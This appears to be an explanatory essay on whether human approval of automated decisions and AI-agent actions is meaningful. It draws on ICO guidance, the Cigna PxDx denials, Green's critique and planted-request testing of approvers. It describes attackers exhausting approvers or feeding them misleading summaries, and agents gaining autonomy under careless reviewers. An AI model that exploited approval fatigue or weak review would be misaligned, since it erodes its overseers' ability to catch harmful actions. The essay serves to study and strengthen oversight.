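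In its draft guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the ICO explains what meaningful human involvement in automated decision-making (ADM) requires. The reviewer should consider the relevant data, understand the system's logic and limits, and have the discretion to change the decision before it takes effect. She should do this for every decision, and the organisation should record her part in it. Spot checks aren't enough, because unchecked decisions have no human involvement.

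The ICO found that many employers fail this test without realising it. Its *Meaningful human involvement* describes a manager whose software marks job applicants green, amber or red. The manager reads the green applications, looks at some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The applicants whom the software scored lowest therefore get no real review, which an average over the whole process would hide.

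The legal tests share four criteria, which carry over to approval requests.

| Criterion | What the approver needs | For "clean up old branches" |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The facts that could change her answer | The branch names, their authors, and the fact that they are on the shared server |
| Competence | An understanding of what the action does | She knows that colleagues use the server's branches |
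| Authority | The power to refuse, without a penalty for using it | "No" stops the deletion, and nobody blames her for the delay |
| Time | Long enough to decide, before the action runs | The agent waits for her, and she isn't answering ten other requests |

Time is the least developed of the four. The ICO says the review must come before the decision takes effect, but neither its guidance nor Article 14 sets a minimum time per review or a maximum number of cases per day.

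### The Cigna claims

In many American states, a doctor at an insurance company must review a claim before the company rejects it on medical grounds. In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022. According to company documents, they spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

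Software called PxDx checked the procedure on each bill against a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considered that procedure necessary. Claims that didn't match went to a company doctor. Former employees said the doctors signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files, and one recalled that signing 50 took ten seconds.

A Cigna spreadsheet listed 121,000 cases under one doctor for January and February 2022. Former Cigna doctors said these were all denials. If she had worked on nothing else for 40 eight-hour days, she would have had less than ten seconds for each. So even if the 1.2-second average is wrong, she can't have studied many files.

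One of the patients was Nick van Terheyden, a physician whose own doctor had ordered a $350 vitamin D test. Cigna refused to pay, and a second company doctor upheld the refusal. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read van Terheyden's medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. Cigna estimated in one document that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx denial, so the number of successful appeals is a poor measure of how many denials were wrong.

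Cigna replied that the story contained factual errors and gross mischaracterisations. It said PxDx covered only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, automatically paid 94% of the claims it checked, and never denied anyone care, because patients had already had the treatment. Doctors reviewed the claims whose codes didn't match. Cigna said they reviewed each one individually and received at most 50 at a time, according to Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’*. In a *Joint Scheduling Report* filed with the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California (2025), Cigna also called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and said a doctor could approve a denial after reviewing the procedure, diagnosis code, coverage policy and other basic claim information.

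Even on that account, the doctor seems to have added little. Someone who compares two codes with a coverage policy repeats the sanity check that the software has just done. Whether a test made sense for a particular patient could depend on his medical history, which the codes leave out. If Cigna's policy makes the code decisive, as the company might argue, then software could have rejected the claims by itself, and the doctor's signature served only to satisfy a rule that a doctor must decide. The 94% figure doesn't help Cigna, because it counts the claims that no doctor had to review.

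Patients sued Cigna in 2023. Cigna argued that it met its health plans' requirement for a decision by a medical director because its doctors used the algorithm. In March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd rejected this reading, writing that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with the plan's plain language (Courthouse News, *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims*, 2025). He dismissed the patients' claim for the unpaid benefits and removed three of the six plaintiffs, whose claims Cigna said PxDx had not processed, but let the rest of the case continue.

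That ruling settled only whether the patients had a plausible legal claim. No court has yet decided how careful the Cigna doctors' reviews were. By August 2026, two named plaintiffs remained and Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to a *Joint Stipulation* filed with the same court (2026). Both sides proposed finishing their written arguments about a class action in March 2027, and the court has scheduled the trial for 30 November 2027.

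### Can a reviewer make a bad system look acceptable?

Ben Green argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. The policies still create a sense of safety, so an agency can adopt a faulty algorithm on the grounds that an official will check its output. When the algorithm causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the official.

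The reporting on Cigna fits Green's argument, even though Cigna isn't a government agency. Cigna needed a doctor to sign off before it could reject claims on medical grounds, and signing took about a second, so it could reject claims in bulk. A company that sells agents could benefit similarly if it answers every complaint about a deleted database by pointing out that the user clicked "yes".

An imperfect reviewer is better than none if the organisation would use the system anyway, since even Anthropic's testers refused some of the dangerous commands. Green's concern is that without the reviewer, the organisation might not have adopted the system, or might have had to fix it first. For example, a reviewer who stops one bad action in seven makes things worse if the organisation would not otherwise have given the agent access to the production database.

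Green would still give people a role, but he would require an agency to justify using the algorithm, show evidence that its form of oversight works, and then get public approval before it starts. This answers his own objection well, because somebody can test whether the oversight works instead of taking the reviewer's presence as assurance. For an agent, the evidence would be how often approvers catch bad requests, measured on requests like those they will receive.

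### Approving every action

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a report on AI safety research with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, largely abandons having people approve each action. In its companion report on agents, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) write that approving every action becomes impossible as agents take longer and more complex chains of actions. They recommend human decisions at defined points, chosen by an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, along with monitoring, batch review and help from AI.

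They cite submissions to the US government in which Anthropic and Perplexity identify approval fatigue as a core vulnerability, and Microsoft argues for escalating only higher-impact or uncertain actions. They also cite Google DeepMind's warning that attackers may deliberately wear approvers out, or give them harmless-looking summaries to exploit automation bias. An approval step that works in ordinary use could then fail against an attacker who has studied it.

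Bengio and colleagues favour graduated autonomy, in which developers relax the approval requirements once an agent has proved reliable. Approvers' answers are an obvious source of evidence about the agent, so the quality of review matters even more under this approach. In the earlier example of 1,000 requests, the careful approver stopped 18 bad ones and the careless approver three. If the company judges the agent by how many bad requests its approvers stop, the agent looks six times as reliable under the careless approver, and it gains more autonomy because that approver missed bad requests.

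### Approval rates and decision times

The easiest way to look for rubber-stamping is to use records the harness already keeps. Guidance from the financial centre Abu Dhabi Global Market recommends tracking how often reviewers accept or reject a system's output and why, and flagging reviewers who routinely agree with it. A flag is a reason to look closer, but it doesn't prove carelessness, because a careful reviewer and a careless one can both approve 97% of requests.

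A better definition of a rubber stamp compares how often a person refuses bad requests with how often she refuses good ones. If she refuses bad requests no more often than good ones, her answers carry no information about the requests, however many she refuses. Someone who refuses one request in ten at random is still a rubber stamp, even though her 90% approval rate is unremarkable. To detect this, the harness needs data on which requests were bad, which the approval record alone doesn't include.

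Decision time is slightly more useful, because a very short time can rule out some kinds of review. Someone who reads four words a second can't read a 60-word request in two seconds. But an approver may not need to read the whole request. A developer who sees "shared server" when she meant her laptop can rightly refuse immediately. A long decision time proves even less, since she may have stopped to answer the phone. A faster review can also be just as good, as it was for people who used the ledger instead of the chronological log.

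Rewarding either number also changes what it measures. ProPublica reported that Cigna's medical directors received a monthly scorecard showing how fast they cleared PxDx cases. If an employer set a minimum review time instead, approvers would probably just wait before clicking.

A manager could also ask a careful colleague to re-examine a sample of approved requests. This finds real mistakes, but slowly. If 20 requests in 1,000 are bad and the approver lets 17 through, a sample of 100 approvals will contain fewer than two of those 17 on average. The colleague also has to know what the user wanted.

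### Planted requests

An organisation can measure the catch rate directly by planting requests that it knows are bad, as the vendor did in the swapped-prompt study of Anthropic's testers. Airports have done this for years with threat image projection, in which software inserts the X-ray image of a weapon into the image of a real passenger's bag. The screener either reports the weapon or lets the bag through, and then learns that it was a test.

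These tests may improve attention as well as measure it, because projected images make targets less rare. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues tried several remedies in the laboratory, and most failed. Brief retraining with common targets and feedback on each answer did work. Participants then kept looking carefully when targets became rare again and the feedback stopped. They searched images on a screen for minutes or hours, so the result doesn't show how long the benefit would last in a job.

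It is harder to show that projection helps screeners find real weapons, because nobody can count the weapons they miss. The test images also have to look real. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger asked screeners to rate a sample of projected images, and the screeners judged about a third of them to contain visual flaws or an unrealistic scene. A screener who learns to spot the flaws will score well on the tests without getting better at finding weapons.

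Realism is easier for an agent in one respect, because the harness can generate planted requests from the same template as genuine ones. The harness must make sure that approving a planted request does nothing. Binding the approval to an action that doesn't exist helps, because no other action can then run under it. The harness should also keep the answers to planted requests out of the agent's conversation and out of any rules it learns from the user's decisions.

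Immediately after a test, the approver should get a message that identifies what she missed: "This was a test. You asked for summary totals, and this file contained individual invoices." Every test also needs to be paired with a measure of how often she refuses good requests.

### How many tests are enough?

If an approver's true catch rate is c, and each planted request gives her the same independent chance of catching it, the chance that she misses all n of them is

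(1 − c)ⁿ

To find the highest catch rate that is still compatible with missing all 20, set this chance to 5% and solve for c:

c = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139

An approver who catches none of 20 planted requests has a true catch rate below about 14%, with 95% confidence. That limit is close to the 13.6% that Anthropic's testers averaged. Other results from 20 tests leave more doubt about the true rate.

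| Caught out of 20 | True catch rate, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | Below 14% |
| 10 | Between 27% and 73% |
| 20 | Above 86% |

Estimating an approver's catch rate to within five percentage points takes about 385 tests if the rate is near 50%, but five tests can usually tell a very good approver from a very bad one. If the pass mark is three out of five, someone with a 90% catch rate would pass 99% of the time, and someone with a 15% catch rate would pass less than 3% of the time.

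A developer who answers ten requests a day, with one in 50 planted, takes 100 working days to complete 20 tests. A team of 40 people at the same pace completes 400 tests in 50 working days. That is enough for a fair estimate of the team's average, though a less precise one than 400 separate people would give, because one person's results tend to be similar.

Hofer and Schwaninger reached a similar conclusion about airports in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (2005). They advised pooling results until the sample is large enough, using a large and representative library of threats, and allowing for the difficulty of each image. A manager who doesn't allow for difficulty may rank staff by how hard their images happened to be.

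### Testing intent judgement

The content of the planted requests determines what they measure. A command to wipe the disk tests whether the approver reads the request and recognises danger. But if pre-validation works, software blocks genuine commands like that before she sees them, so she can tell that the planted one is a test. Such tests also teach her to look for malformed or forbidden commands, when her job is to notice valid ones that she doesn't want.

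To test intent judgement, the request has to pass every sanity check and still be wrong for this user and this task.

| Planted request | Sanity checks | What the user wanted | What a refusal shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a branch that doesn't exist | Fails | Irrelevant | She checks facts that software should have checked |
| Wipe the disk | Fails a fixed rule | Nobody would want it | She recognises an obvious danger |
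| Delete ten merged branches from the server | Passes | She wrote "only on my laptop" | She compares the request with her instruction |
| Delete ten merged branches from her laptop | Passes | She asked for this | She refuses too much |

An approver could refuse all the forbidden commands and none of the unwanted ones. The average of her two catch rates would be 50%, although she caught none of the requests she is there to judge. The harness should therefore report the two rates separately.

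Good tests of intent are harder to write because somebody has to know the right answer. The safest source for that answer is a limit the user has stated in writing. The harness can take a genuine request and change the one detail the limit covers, such as the recipient of a file or the location of the branches. An organisation whose approvers act for other people can write short cases with instructions and keep only those on which several experienced staff independently agree. Otherwise, its answer key would be open to dispute, as AmPermBench's was.

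Even a written limit can be out of date if the user has changed her mind, as some of Yan's participants may have done. After each test, the harness can ask her whether she would have wanted the action. If she says yes, the result shouldn't count as a miss. Some people will say yes to excuse a careless click, so the measured catch rate will be slightly too high.

Nobody appears to have published data on how often reviewers catch planted requests like these in everyday agent use. The closest evidence comes from experiments with invented tasks, where people approved between a quarter and two-thirds of the unsafe or unrequested actions, depending on the design.

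### Costs and fairness to staff

One planted request in 50 adds only about 2% to the number of requests, so the larger drawback is the effect on trust. If genuine bad requests are rarer than planted ones, most of the suspicious requests an approver sees will be tests, and she may conclude that nothing is ever at stake. Telling her about the genuine bad requests that she or her colleagues stopped would help to correct that. The organisation should also tell her to treat every request as real, so that she doesn't approve a strange one out of curiosity.

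The organisation should tell staff that it runs tests and how it will use the results, but not when a test is coming. Anthropic's testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what, which is reasonable in a short paid study. An employee whose job could depend on the results has a stronger claim to know. A developer who uses an agent for her own work is a customer, so the harness should let her switch tests off.

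Small samples make individual scores especially unfair. An approver with a true catch rate of 70% would fail the five-question test about 16% of the time by chance. In a team of 20 such approvers, about three would fail. Low scores across a whole team suggest a problem with the requests, the workload or the screen design, which retraining individuals won't fix. It would also be unfair to judge a person who answers 200 requests a day by the same standard as one who answers five.

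Automatically penalizing approvers for their test scores may also conflict with the law the tests were meant to satisfy. The ICO gives the example of a factory worker whose pay is set by an algorithm from performance data, and treats this as a solely automated decision because nobody reviews the result. It does not treat a lateness warning that way if a manager issues it after reviewing the data. A manager acting on an approver's test results would likewise have to review which requests she missed, how hard they were and how many others she was answering at the time.
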